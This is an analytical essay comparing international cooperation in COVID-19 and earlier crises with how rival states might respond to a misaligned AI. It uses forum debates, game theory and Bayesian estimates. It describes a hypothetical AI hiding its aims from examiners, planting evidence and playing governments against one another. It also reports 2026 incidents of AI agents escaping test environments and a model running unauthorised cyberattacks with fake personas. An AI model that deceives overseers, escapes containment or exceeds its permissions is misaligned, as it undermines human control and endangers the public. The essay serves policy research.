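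The Federal Reserve and five other central banks cut the price of dollar loans made through their swap lines on 15 March, according to the Federal Reserve's *Coordinated Central Bank Action to Enhance the Provision of U.S. Dollar Liquidity* (2020). Four days later, the Federal Reserve (2020) offered temporary swap lines to nine more central banks, with limits of $60 billion for six and $30 billion for the other three. Borrowing through the swap lines peaked at $449 billion in late May, compared with $598 billion in the 2008 financial crisis, according to Choi, Goldberg and colleagues (2022). Japan's central bank and the European Central Bank accounted for about 82 percent of the peak.

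The Federal Reserve could act within days because it had opened swap lines with the same 14 central banks during the 2008 crisis, though not all of them borrowed then. Five of the lines had been permanent since 2013. The Federal Reserve was also protecting American markets. Foreign governments and central banks that needed dollars were selling US government bonds, and their holdings fell by nearly $150 billion in March alone. The Federal Reserve could create the dollars it lent, so lending abroad did not delay loans to Americans the way sharing vaccine doses could delay vaccinations at home.

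Choi and colleagues work for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, so they are judging their own institution's programme when they credit it with calming markets. The network is also limited evidence about cooperation between rivals, because none of its 14 central banks was Chinese, Russian or Indian. The Federal Reserve did create a second facility in March 2020 that let a wider group of foreign institutions borrow dollars against their American bonds, but they had made little use of it by 2022.

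### Joint vaccines and joint debt in the European Union

EU members blocked mask shipments to one another in early March 2020, but three months later they agreed to buy vaccines together. Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands, which had begun negotiating as a group, handed the task to the European Commission. By the end of 2021 the EU had signed contracts worth €71 billion for up to 4.6 billion doses, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (2022). Small members that could not have outbid Germany received doses at the same time as Germany.

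Joint purchasing also had drawbacks. The EU started later than Britain and the United States, and the European Court of Auditors found that none of its eight advance purchase agreements gave it priority access to doses, whereas the British and American contracts did. Countries outside the EU gained little from European unity. The EU had ordered about ten doses per resident from the same limited world supply that COVAX was trying to buy from.

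EU governments cooperated more closely on money. In spring 2020, Germany and the Netherlands opposed issuing common debt to help the worst-hit countries. In July, after a summit lasting more than four days, all 27 leaders agreed that the EU would borrow up to €750 billion. Most of it was for the Recovery and Resilience Facility, which gives members grants and loans in return for reforms and investments. The Brussels Times' *EU nations face strict 2026 deadlines as recovery fund enters final stage* puts the facility at €723.8 billion, but governments did not take up all the loans available. According to Eunews, the facility had paid out €440 billion by its August 2026 deadline, with another €133 billion due by the end of the year.

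The EU's joint borrowing is the clearest case in the pandemic of governments accepting a lasting cost for one another's benefit, since some members will repay more than they received. Richer members also had selfish reasons to agree, because an Italian financial collapse would have damaged their exports and the euro. But EU members already shared a court, a budget and, in most cases, a currency.

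### What made cooperation easier

The successes share several features, but some of these also appear in the failures. Specialists rather than ministers made the daily decisions in the drug trials and the swap lines. But specialists also ran COVAX, which is among the failures, and the EU's debt agreement succeeded although heads of government negotiated it personally. The number of parties does not explain much either. The Solidarity trial succeeded with 35 countries taking part, while a few rich buyers were enough to exhaust the early vaccine supply.

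Existing channels helped states cooperate, but they were not sufficient. The Federal Reserve reused currency swap agreements it had made with other central banks in 2008, and Zhang Yongzhen's team posted the coronavirus genome on a website where virologists already exchanged data. COVAX, by contrast, had to build a purchasing system while its competitors were signing vaccine contracts. Yet bans on exporting masks spread among EU members despite the many institutions that connected them.

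The most consistent difference between the cases where states cooperated and those where they did not is whether sharing meant going without, as it did with masks and early vaccine doses. States could share genomes, trial results and newly created dollars with little loss to themselves, and they often gained as well. EU vaccine purchasing is the main exception. Members shared scarce doses, but only with one another and under a contract that guaranteed each a portion.

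### Four earlier crises

Rivals cooperated more closely in some earlier crises than in the pandemic. In 1958, at the height of the Cold War, the Soviet Union proposed that WHO eradicate smallpox. The campaign had little money until 1966, when member states approved a larger budget by two votes. Donald Henderson, an American, then led the campaign, and the Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

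The United States and the Soviet Union had both eliminated smallpox at home before the global eradication campaign began, so neither had to choose between its own citizens and foreigners when it gave away vaccine. They still stood to gain, because eradication would let them stop vaccinating their own people and checking travellers. Donating smallpox vaccine was much more like sharing surplus COVID-19 doses than sharing the first ones.

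Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until workers at a Swedish plant detected radiation two days later, and it gave a full account only in late August. In September governments adopted two conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear technology. One requires a country to report an accident that could spread radiation abroad, and the other covers emergency help. The IAEA had already written voluntary guidelines on both subjects.

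These conventions covered sharing information and providing assistance, which are relatively easy for states to promise. States did not agree on a binding treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994. The response to Chernobyl therefore shows that rivals can agree quickly to report a danger, but it is weaker evidence that they will quickly accept limits on the activity that causes it.

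The Montreal Protocol of 1987 did impose such limits. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers resisted regulation for a decade. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, and the largest manufacturer, DuPont, came to support international controls while it developed substitutes it could sell.

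The protocol first required industrial countries to halve their use of the main chemicals, and governments tightened it as substitutes improved. It also penalized countries that stayed outside by restricting trade with them. From 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. The world has since phased out 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990 levels.

In the 2008 financial crisis, governments and central banks rescued banks and lent heavily to keep credit flowing. Leaders of the G20 countries, including rivals, began holding summits and in April 2009 announced $1.1 trillion in support for the world economy. Regulators later agreed on stricter rules, known as Basel III, for the capital that banks must hold. Poorer countries had little influence over these reforms, even though the crisis had harmed them too.

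### The conditions that researchers propose

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, ask when a crisis leads to lasting international rules. They compare the 2008 crisis and COVID-19 with WannaCry, a malicious program that locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. They conclude that the response to the 2008 crisis succeeded because four conditions held at once:

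- the harm fell on all the major powers alike;
- capable institutions already existed;
- people understood and agreed on what was happening;
- a few officials had the authority to act quickly.

In their view, COVID-19 met none of these conditions well enough. Its origin was disputed, experts became political targets, WHO could not enforce its rules, and governments put national interests first. The WannaCry cyberattack led Britain to reorganise its response to such attacks, but it produced few international rules because no international body was responsible for the problem.

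Other researchers have studied warning shots, events short of catastrophe that show a much greater danger is real. They draw a similar list of factors from nuclear accidents, the ozone hole and COVID-19: an established institution, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, aligned political incentives, and a solution that is ready to use. The ready solution is a useful addition, since the IAEA had its guidelines and DuPont was developing its substitutes.

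| Crisis | Harm to the major powers | Institution in place | Cause clear at the time | Solution ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Small, as both superpowers were free of it | WHO | Yes | Yes |
| Chernobyl | Heavy in the Soviet Union, some in Europe, little in the United States | IAEA | Yes, once Moscow admitted the accident | Partly |
| Ozone loss | Shared but gradual | UN Environment Programme | Not fully | Partly |
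| 2008 financial crisis | Severe in the West, less direct in China | Central banks, finance ministries, G20 | Largely | Partly |
| COVID-19 | Severe but uneven | WHO | The virus was known, its origin disputed | Vaccine after a year, in short supply |

In each case, the major powers shared a reason to want the problem solved, but this did not require them to be suffering equally from it. Smallpox was doing little harm to either superpower at home, and Chernobyl damaged the Soviet Union far more than the United States. In the 2008 financial crisis, China's large banks did not fail as Western ones did.

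A clear cause seems to help states cooperate, but they have acted without one. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two weeks before an American-led expedition announced strong evidence that chlorofluorocarbons were responsible for the Antarctic ozone hole. An obvious culprit does not always prevent cooperation either. Many governments blamed the United States for the 2008 crisis, which began in its mortgage market, but they still worked with American officials. States also cooperated after Chernobyl, although everyone knew the reactor was Soviet. The dispute over COVID-19's origin differed because China might have had to release evidence against itself, whereas the Soviet Union could no longer deny the accident.

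Every international success involved an existing institution, but WHO already existed when the pandemic began. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute its failure to its lack of enforcement powers. However, WHO had led the smallpox campaign with no power to compel anyone, and the IAEA succeeded even though it could not demand access to the damaged Soviet reactor in 1986. The IAEA had a narrower task, because it needed only to bring governments together to write rules for future accidents, while WHO was trying to change their conduct during an emergency.

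Concentrated authority is most convincing as an explanation for cooperation among the central banks. It does not explain the Montreal Protocol, which diplomats negotiated over many months, or the smallpox campaign, which needed the consent of each country where its staff worked. Quick decisions can also undermine cooperation, as when Germany banned mask exports only a day after France requisitioned masks.

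Nuclear accidents provide another test. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 released little radiation and produced no treaty, which is consistent with the cross-border condition. The Fukushima disaster in Japan in 2011 received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, and the IAEA was better established than it had been in 1986, but governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan. One possible explanation is that the main treaties already existed. If so, a crisis may also fail to produce a new agreement because an earlier agreement has filled the obvious gap.

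### Few cases, chosen with hindsight

The lists of conditions are based on a handful of events. Wilkinson and colleagues chose three crises that differed in scale and in the kind of response, and relied on existing research and expert interviews. They acknowledge that this is not a comprehensive audit. Most of the other comparisons are famous because they ended in a treaty, and a crisis that governments discussed for a few weeks and then forgot is unlikely to appear in any sample.

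With so few cases, some conditions will match the outcomes by luck. If a coin toss decided whether a condition was present in each crisis, that condition would still have a one in eight chance of matching the outcomes of three crises perfectly. A researcher who considers 20 such conditions should expect two or three to match.

The researchers also knew how each crisis had ended before they decided which features mattered. This makes it easy to describe the harm in 2008 as equal and the harm from COVID-19 as unequal, although both reached every major economy and hurt some much more than others. The Chatham House paper's list also changes between the discussion of 2008 and the final lessons, where a sector with respected technical experts replaces concentrated authority. The condition that political incentives must align means little more than that governments cooperate when they want to, unless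 researchers can measure those incentives beforehand.

Comparisons within one crisis avoid some of these difficulties. EU members hoarded masks in March 2020 but were sharing vaccines by the following winter, under mostly the same leaders and against the same virus. The United States lent dollars to Mexico's central bank in the same spring that it briefly restricted mask exports to Mexico. The severity of the pandemic and relations between these countries cannot explain such differences, so the goods themselves and the agreements already covering them are more likely causes.

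## How far the pandemic resembles a fast-moving AI threat

Scarce goods and existing agreements seem to have shaped cooperation in the pandemic more than the size of the danger did. An AI crisis would involve different goods and agreements, so the pandemic may be a poor guide to it. AI safety writers have argued about whether the comparison holds since the spring of 2020. Pessimists argue that institutions handled the pandemic badly and will probably handle an AI crisis badly too, because it shares the features that caused the failure. A critic can accept their account of the pandemic and still reject the conclusion by finding a relevant difference between the two dangers.

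Most of these writers asked whether governments would act sensibly, not whether rivals would unite. The questions are connected, because a government that doesn't believe in a danger has no reason to join others against it, but a government can also act sensibly on its own.

### Krakovna's case and the replies

AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna argued in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020) that the pandemic had offered the same advantages many people expect from a slow AI takeoff, and that most institutions wasted them. Those people expect a slow takeoff to be safer than a fast one because it would give them time to learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree that there is a problem. Krakovna took a slow takeoff to mean that world economic output would double over four years before it first doubled within a single year.

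The lessons governments learned from SARS did not apply well to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Methods that work on weak AI systems might similarly fail on stronger ones. Western governments had at least a month of warning while the virus spread in China, yet most did not stock up on protective equipment or build testing capacity. These were cheap precautions against a familiar danger, and Krakovna expected governments to do worse with a danger that is harder to imagine. As late as March 2020, people were dismissing the virus as "just like the flu", so anyone who acted in time risked looking hysterical. She thought the same would happen with AI if people kept deciding that each new advance was not real AI.

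Krakovna called her post fairly speculative. When she later reviewed it, she found more examples of ignored lessons, such as Britain's delay in locking down against the Alpha variant because ministers did not want to cancel Christmas. But she also thought governments had reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus. This gave her some hope that institutions could learn from smaller AI disasters and respond better, at least to similar dangers.

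Rohin Shah, who edited a newsletter on AI safety research, replied that a slow takeoff would differ from the pandemic in three ways:

- The pandemic brought new problems, such as worldwide shortages of supplies, but the underlying causes of misalignment would change little as AI systems grew more powerful.
- Institutions took about two months to act in 2020, which was too slow for the virus but would be fast enough for a takeoff lasting years.
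- People can prevent misaligned AI by not deploying it, whereas they cannot stop new diseases from appearing and must limit the damage afterwards.

Other contributors objected that governments had failed at problems they already understood, and that some countries had done well using only public information. Shah accepted that this weakened his claim about new problems, though not the rest of his case. Krakovna added that anyone planning for a respiratory pandemic could have predicted a shortage of masks. She also thought people could prevent some pandemics by reducing contact with wild animals and making laboratories safer. Shah conceded that a slow takeoff might never produce a moment of crisis that speeds up decisions.

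Part of the disagreement concerns how much people can learn from a small failure. Shah gave the example of an AI system in a boat-racing game that learned to go in circles collecting turbo boosts, because this earned more points than finishing the race. People could draw the narrow lesson that this game needs a better scoring rule, or the much broader one that AI systems may pursue a measure of success in ways nobody wanted. If institutions draw only narrow lessons, they will be unprepared for each new kind of failure, as they were for COVID-19 after SARS.

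Shah thought institutions worked well enough to keep the probability of extinction in a slow takeoff below 80 percent, and probably below 50 percent. He reasoned that people could coordinate not to build AI if aligning it turned out to be impossible. Evidence about pandemic preparation bears only indirectly on this claim about unity.

Matthew Barnett, another contributor, thought the virus resembled a fast takeoff more than a slow one. It appeared suddenly, having played no part in the world before, whereas in a slow takeoff AI systems around the world would improve gradually. He also expected the effects of AI to be as obvious as those of cars, but it had taken months of careful data analysis to establish that COVID-19 was worse than seasonal flu.

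One reply to Barnett was that swine flu, bird flu and Ebola had been ample warning of a pandemic. Krakovna suggested that the response in 2020 is most relevant to an AI takeoff lasting months, and the poor preparation before 2020 to one lasting years. She also doubted that visible effects would produce agreement about the danger, since someone with a household robot might point out that it was not trying to take over the world.

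Events have supported both of them so far. The effects of AI are now obvious, and alarm about it has spread far beyond specialists. But in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, the economics writer Smith (September 2026) still thought that someone needed to make sceptics, and China, "properly scared".

Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to these forums, was more pessimistic than Krakovna. He predicted that AI risk would become a partisan issue and that dangerous systems would easily find human allies to obstruct an effective response. Krakovna had been pessimistic only if institutions failed to improve. Dai replied that political dysfunction is such a well-known problem that people would already have applied any easy remedy. Krakovna answered that AI might help improve institutions during a slow takeoff, though she was not confident that it would. She said the pandemic had changed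 her view of AI risk only slightly.

### Stronger action than forecasters expected

*Coronavirus as a test run for x risks* agrees with Krakovna that preparation was poor but draws a contrary lesson from the response once the danger was close. British behavioural scientists had been almost certain that the public would not obey a strict lockdown well enough, but compliance was higher than expected. On 1 March 2020, Dai forecast that 190 million to 760 million people would eventually die. The WHO later estimated 22.1 million excess deaths for 2020 to 2023.

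Human behaviour explains only part of that error. Early data implied that 10 to 20 percent of infected people would need hospital care, but a later estimate was 4.4 percent. Vaccines also arrived sooner than almost anyone expected and saved millions of lives. Still, the number of people each patient infected fell much further than many forecasters had thought possible, from between three and four without countermeasures to between 0.6 and 0.8 under European lockdowns. Even places with little government planning often kept it near one.

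The post explains this by comparing society to a thermostat. People stayed at home when cases rose and went out again when cases fell, which held infections roughly steady. This works only if people get frequent, reliable news about the danger and have enough time to react. The same late reaction would have stopped a virus that spread half as easily, but would have failed against one for which each patient infected eight others.

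If an AI threat followed the same pattern, warning signs would mount over a couple of years while officials offered reassurance and people learned little from small disasters. Attitudes would then change suddenly, and governments would restrict AI development just before the crisis, or just too late. A little warning might therefore help a great deal, even if governments seemed to be wasting it.

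One objection is that people who isolated themselves in 2020 were protecting themselves as well as others, which may explain why individuals reacted strongly while most governments did so little in January and February. A country or company that stops an AI project, by contrast, gives up the benefits while everyone shares in the safety. Another critic thought a last-minute ban would soon fail, because researchers would find ways to build powerful systems with less computing power and persuasive AI could weaken support for the law.

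A late reaction to a global danger also helps only if several governments react at about the same time. COVID-19 infections rose in most rich countries within weeks of one another, so their voters became frightened almost together. An AI scare might begin with an accident in one country that a rival country sees mainly as a chance to catch up.

### The gain-of-function test and later proposals

In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Nate Soares treated pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. He focused on gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to study it. He argued that if governments could not agree to ban this research after a pandemic that had killed millions, they would not coordinate in the much harder case of AI. A few researchers with public grants wanted to continue the work on viruses,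 while enormous commercial interests favoured rapid progress in AI.

Critics of Soares answered that COVID-19 was only one example. Governments had acted forcefully after the attacks of 11 September 2001, fixed their computers before the year 2000, tracked dangerous asteroids, and cooperated to secure Soviet nuclear weapons after the Cold War. A government can also fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one, and limiting the spread of nuclear weapons was probably harder than banning a few experiments. A defender of Soares replied that AI is harder than any of these.

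One of the critics asked whether Soares would change his mind if governments did restrict gain-of-function research. The White House later did so, banning federal funding for the research in July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026). CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* also describes closer scrutiny of foreign partnerships. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026) reports that the policy bars seven kinds of experiment, including any that revive extinct pathogens such as the 1918 flu virus. Scientists who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

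This counts against the claim that warning shots achieve nothing, but it is poor evidence of unity. The United States acted alone, more than six years after the outbreak, and the policy denies federal money to researchers in China. It will not cover privately funded work unless Congress passes a law. Even some scientists who favour tighter control worry that the wording is vague, according to the article on Huxiu. About half of the 40 projects already suspended concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

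A more hopeful view is that people react more strongly when they have someone to blame. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a 2022 forum post, compares an AI disaster with the Three Mile Island accident, which has not been conclusively linked to any deaths but led to rules so strict that new American reactors became uneconomic. The post predicts a similar or stronger reaction if a technology company caused millions of deaths. Readers replied that strict rules for civilian reactors had left military nuclear programmes largely untouched, and that an American clampdown might push AI research abroad or into secrecy. The accident is good evidence that blame can produce regulation at home, but it led to no treaty, so it does not show that blame brings rivals together.

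Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, proposes an early-warning system for AI dangers, of the kind that health agencies use for outbreaks. Yang argues that diplomats are following the wrong example when they plan a hotline like the one between Washington and Moscow. Nuclear weapons belong to a handful of states, which keep them in known places under a chain of command, whereas AI models spread across borders, often through private companies. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, Chinese models grew from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September.

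An early-warning system suits a danger that could begin in many places, but the pandemic response first went wrong in disease reporting. In January 2020 Chinese officials stopped laboratories from publishing the virus's genome. A government or company that discovered a dangerous AI system would also fear blame, and would worry that reporting it would reveal valuable technology. An AI warning system would need a way to verify information independently, which governments have still not given WHO.

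### Seven features compared

The table compares COVID-19 with a misaligned AI on seven features. The last column shows how each difference changes the chance that rivals would unite, compared with the pandemic.

| Feature | COVID-19 | Misaligned AI | Unity among rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | About 22 million excess deaths in four years | Possibly the death of everyone | Likelier, if leaders believe it |
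| Speed | Worldwide within weeks | Days to years | Likelier if slow, less likely if fast |
| Visibility | Tests and death counts | Obvious uses, possibly hidden aims | Less likely |
| Attribution | Origin still in dispute | A known company, or disputed | Less likely |
| Key actors | More than 190 governments | Two leading countries and a few companies | Likelier |
| Scarcity of the remedy | Severe until late 2021 | Slight, if the remedy is restraint | Likelier |
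| Prevention | Possible in part | Possible if nobody builds the system | Likelier, but only early on |

Excess deaths from COVID-19 were less than 0.3 percent of the world's population, and wealth partly protected some countries. Wealth could not protect any country from an AI able to defeat everyone. But leaders must believe in such a threat before they will act on it, and experts can give only rough probabilities. In a message that Smith reproduces, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk*, an opinion article, describes scientists and policymakers from rival countries repeatedly agreeing on the dangers at conferences, then returning to competition. Agreement that a threat is severe may be necessary for unity, but it has not been enough.

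Governments needed five months to agree on the nuclear accident conventions and more than three years to negotiate the Pandemic Agreement, so in a takeoff lasting days or months they would have to rely on the arrangements they already had. But a fast takeoff could also be easier to stop, because people more readily refuse one large, obvious risk than a series of small steps. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* compares a fast takeoff to the first atomic bomb test or the start of a new particle collider, which each had a clear moment to stop. It tentatively concludes that people would halt such a project if critics had a clear and plausible argument against it. In a slow takeoff, researchers might take each step without weighing the whole risk. A takeoff of several years would be the most favourable for unity if it included at least one clear moment to stop, but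 nobody can arrange that in advance.

Barnett was right that AI's effects would be easy to see, but a government needs to know whether a capable system has goals that its makers did not intend. Doctors could test a patient for the virus by mid-January 2020, and a positive test meant the same thing in Beijing as in Washington. No comparably simple test exists for misalignment, and a system that was hiding its aims would behave well whenever it expected to be examined. Ministers in two countries could therefore disagree about whether the same system was dangerous.

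The Chatham House paper by Wilkinson and colleagues contradicts the hopeful view of blame. It describes COVID-19 as the "failure mode" for AI crises and lists the kinds of crisis least likely to lead to lasting rules: those with contested origins, those where expertise has become political, and those where governments can blame a particular party instead of admitting a shared weakness. An AI accident could easily have all three features. If an American or Chinese company were clearly responsible, the other country's government would have a grievance. If the cause were unclear, each government could suspect the other. One reader of the 2022 forum post imagined a nuclear explosion that some experts attribute to an AI and others to hackers, terrorists or an accident. In this scenario, the evidence a year later points fairly convincingly to an AI, but the public is still unsure and the news has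 moved on.

The small number of leading AI powers is more encouraging. China and the United States are far ahead of other countries and together outspend the rest of the world, according to Chatham House. Two governments can reach an agreement more easily than 190 can, and each can watch the other closely. However, they are each other's main rivals, and Yang's figures suggest that capable models spread quickly once companies release them. The advantage also depends on whether the most dangerous systems continue to need huge amounts of specialised hardware, because an agreement between the two governments would not be enough if someone could build such a system on a laptop.

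If the remedy for an AI threat is restraint, one country can exercise it without using up anything another country needs. A method for making AI safer would also be more like a genome sequence than a vaccine dose, because countries could share it without running out. This removes scarcity, the most consistent obstacle to cooperation in 2020 and 2021. Some scarcity might return in a crisis, for instance if defending against a hostile system required advanced chips or experts in short supply.

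Shah's point about prevention is correct, though it makes early action more important. Governments could argue over vaccines in 2021 and still save lives by sharing them in 2022. They might not get a second chance after a powerful misaligned system escaped their control. Unity would therefore be most useful before a disaster, when the evidence for the danger is weakest.

### States want powerful AI

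During the pandemic, ministers disagreed about lockdowns and about who should get vaccines first, but they all wanted fewer infections, at least within their own borders. With AI, governments want the powerful systems that may put everyone at risk. According to Chatham House, the main prize in the competition over AI is a level of AI that would give the winner a strategic advantage no rival could match. Reported private investment in AI reached $110 billion in the United States in 2025, and analysts expected total Chinese investment to reach $98 billion.

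This difference affects every stage of an agreement. A country that broke a promise to share vaccine gained some months of protection, but one that broke a promise to halt AI development might gain lasting power over the country that kept it. Companies and investors would press for exceptions, and each month without a disaster would make the halt look more expensive. In a comparison quoted by a defender of Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, said nuclear weapons would be more like AI if they produced more gold as their owners turned up a dial, until at some unpredictable setting the atmosphere caught fire.

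An opinion article in the Washington Examiner by Joe Borelli, a former New York politician, illustrates how this affects people who already take the danger seriously. Borelli likens AI development to gain-of-function research and supports the ban on funding that research, yet he writes that the government should not "under any circumstance" treat AI companies the same way. He favours mandatory accident reporting and possibly some control over the pace of development, but thinks even that would be futile unless China did the same.

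*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that states that understood their own interests would not race to build superintelligent AI. It starts from the assumptions that usually justify a race, that such AI would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. If so, a rival about to lose would have reason to attack, and the leader might lose control of its own system in the rush. The paper also warns of a threat to liberal democracy. It concludes that each side would prefer a joint halt to winning and mainly needs to trust the other to halt too, as in a stag hunt.

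Whether that is true depends on how likely a government thinks it is to lose control, and on how bad it thinks that would be. Suppose it values a safe victory at 100 points, a joint halt at 60 and a loss of control at 0. If its rival has already stopped, racing on alone is worth 100 × (1 − c), where c is the chance of losing control. The government does better by racing unless c is above 40 percent. If it instead values a loss of control at −900, because everyone might die, racing is worth 100 − 1,000c, and a halt is better whenever c is above 4 percent. A leader who believed the risk was 10 percent would therefore race under the first set of values and stop under the second.

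These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why rivals who agree on the probability of disaster may still disagree about stopping. All governments want AI, but only if they can control it. If a powerful system clearly acted against its makers, leaders would no longer see it as a prize, and their interests would be much closer than they were over vaccines. Leaders might also feel more directly threatened than they did by COVID-19, which left states intact and gave some of them new powers. But until something goes badly wrong, a dangerous system may look exactly like a useful one.

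### An AI could exploit divisions on purpose

Human quarrels helped the virus spread, though it had no intention of causing them. People spread false stories about it, governments accused one another of causing it, and officials hid bad news, all for reasons of their own. A capable misaligned AI could deliberately try to cause the same kind of behavior. It could offer a government a military advantage in return for protection, plant evidence that a rival's laboratory had caused an accident, or tell each side that the other was secretly breaking an agreement. A small increase in suspicion can be enough to end cooperation in a stag hunt, where each side benefits from cooperating only if the others do too.

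Dai predicted that an AI would have human allies. The virus had nothing to offer the people who played it down, but an AI could make its supporters rich, and many of them might sincerely believe that it was harmless. Persuading a few legislators or one general might be enough to delay a response. Current systems have shown some of the necessary skills. According to the Washington Examiner, an Anthropic model created fake personas while carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Playing two governments off against each other for months would be much harder than deceiving a few people online.

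A thinking enemy may also be easier to unite against than a virus. In De Jaegher and Hoyer's model, members of a group have more reason to cooperate against such an opponent than against nature. A hostile AI would also resemble Reagan's aliens much more than the virus did. Governments that discovered it had been deceiving them all would have a common grievance and a good reason to share what they knew.

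That argument assumes that the members know they are under attack. An intelligent opponent that understood the common-enemy effect would avoid triggering it by appearing useful, or by threatening only one country and reassuring the rest. In the same model, if the defence is only as strong as its weakest part, the AI needs to win over only one important member. The ability to exploit divisions therefore makes unity less likely while the AI can stay hidden or seem loyal, but may make unity more likely once the AI has shown itself, if people can still act against the AI.

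### How much the pandemic should change an estimate

A short calculation with invented figures can show how strong the evidence from COVID-19 is. Suppose that before 2020 someone gave a 50 percent chance that rival powers would unite against a misaligned AI. Suppose also that the kind of disunity seen in the pandemic had a 60 percent chance of occurring if rivals would unite against AI, and a 90 percent chance if they would not. The 60 percent figure is fairly high because rich countries could partly protect themselves from the virus, which gave even cooperative governments some reason to hoard.

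Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability, multiplies the initial probability of each possibility by how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true. Unity gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and its absence gets 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The chance of unity therefore falls from 50 percent to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.45), or 40 percent. On these assumptions, the pandemic justifies only somewhat more pessimism.

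| Assumption | Starting chance of unity | Disunity in 2020 if rivals would unite against AI | Disunity in 2020 if they would not | Revised chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 50 percent | 0.6 | 0.9 | 40 percent |
| The pandemic is an easier test than AI | 50 percent | 0.3 | 0.9 | 25 percent |
| The pandemic has only an even chance of being relevant | 50 percent | 0.675 | 0.825 | 45 percent |
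| Hopeful comparison class | 80 percent | 0.6 | 0.9 | 73 percent |
| Discouraging comparison class | 20 percent | 0.6 | 0.9 | 14 percent |

Soares's reasoning corresponds to the row with a result of 25 percent. If uniting against a virus is easier than uniting against AI, then states capable of the harder task should have managed the easier one, and their failure is strong evidence that they could not unite against AI. That states want AI suggests it is the harder case, but the severity of the threat, the small number of leading powers and the lack of a scarce remedy might make it the easier one. Someone who gives weight to both sets of differences should stay closer to the basic example.

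The row on relevance allows for the possibility that the pandemic has nothing to teach about AI. In that case, the probability of disunity during the pandemic was the same whatever rivals would do about AI, and is taken to be 0.75 in this example. Giving equal weight to relevance and irrelevance changes the probabilities of disunity from 0.6 and 0.9 to 0.675 and 0.825, which halves the effect of the evidence.

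The starting figure matters more than any of this, and it depends on which past cases a reader treats as similar. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* lists ozone loss, infectious disease, climate change and nuclear proliferation as threats that states with very different worldviews have tackled together, and adds recent treaties on cybercrime and the ocean. A reader who thinks AI belongs with these threats might start at 80 percent. Wilkinson and colleagues treat climate change as a warning, because disputes over responsibility and expensive remedies have led to commitments that fall short. A reader who thinks of AI as another valuable technology that countries are reluctant to limit might start at 20 percent. After the same evidence from COVID-19, these two readers are still 59 percentage points apart.

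The hopeful class consists largely of famous successes, so 80 percent is probably too high. If the comparison class already includes COVID-19, using the pandemic again to revise the result counts it twice. Treating the mask bans and the vaccine purchases as separate evidence, and so applying the basic example twice, would lower the chance of unity to 31 percent. This would also be a mistake, because frightened governments made both decisions during the same emergency, and anyone who knew about the mask bans could have predicted much of what followed.

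## How states have responded to AI dangers so far

How governments treat AI is more direct evidence than past crises about whether rivals would unite against a misaligned AI, and some of this evidence came in 2026. That summer, AI agents, which carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, escaped from their test environments. The presidents of the United States and China met three times between May and November.

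### A small warning shot

OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills in July 2026 when the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that a recent Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

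These incidents were far from catastrophic, but they showed that a developer can lose control of a system during a test meant to contain it. The agents need not have had aims of their own, since a system may break out of a test simply to finish the task it was given.

The escapes were much easier to attribute than COVID-19, because both companies disclosed what had happened. But both are American, so officials in Beijing could treat the escapes as an American problem. A defender of the common-enemy hypothesis could fairly say that the incidents did not yet threaten everyone.

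The European Union responded with an existing law, the AI Act of 2024. In August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The office judged the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, which the Commission made public in October. Formal cases could open in December or slip to January, Faisal reports, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

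The Commission was still deciding whether to open a case about five months after the first escape, while governments had adopted two treaties in the five months after Chernobyl. But the AI Office can fine a company that breaks the rules, whereas WHO could only ask China for records. How far this power extends is uncertain, as Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such tests outside the Act.

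The American government relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September, President Trump and leading AI companies signed a set of them called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his administration's name for AI in general.

### September at the United Nations

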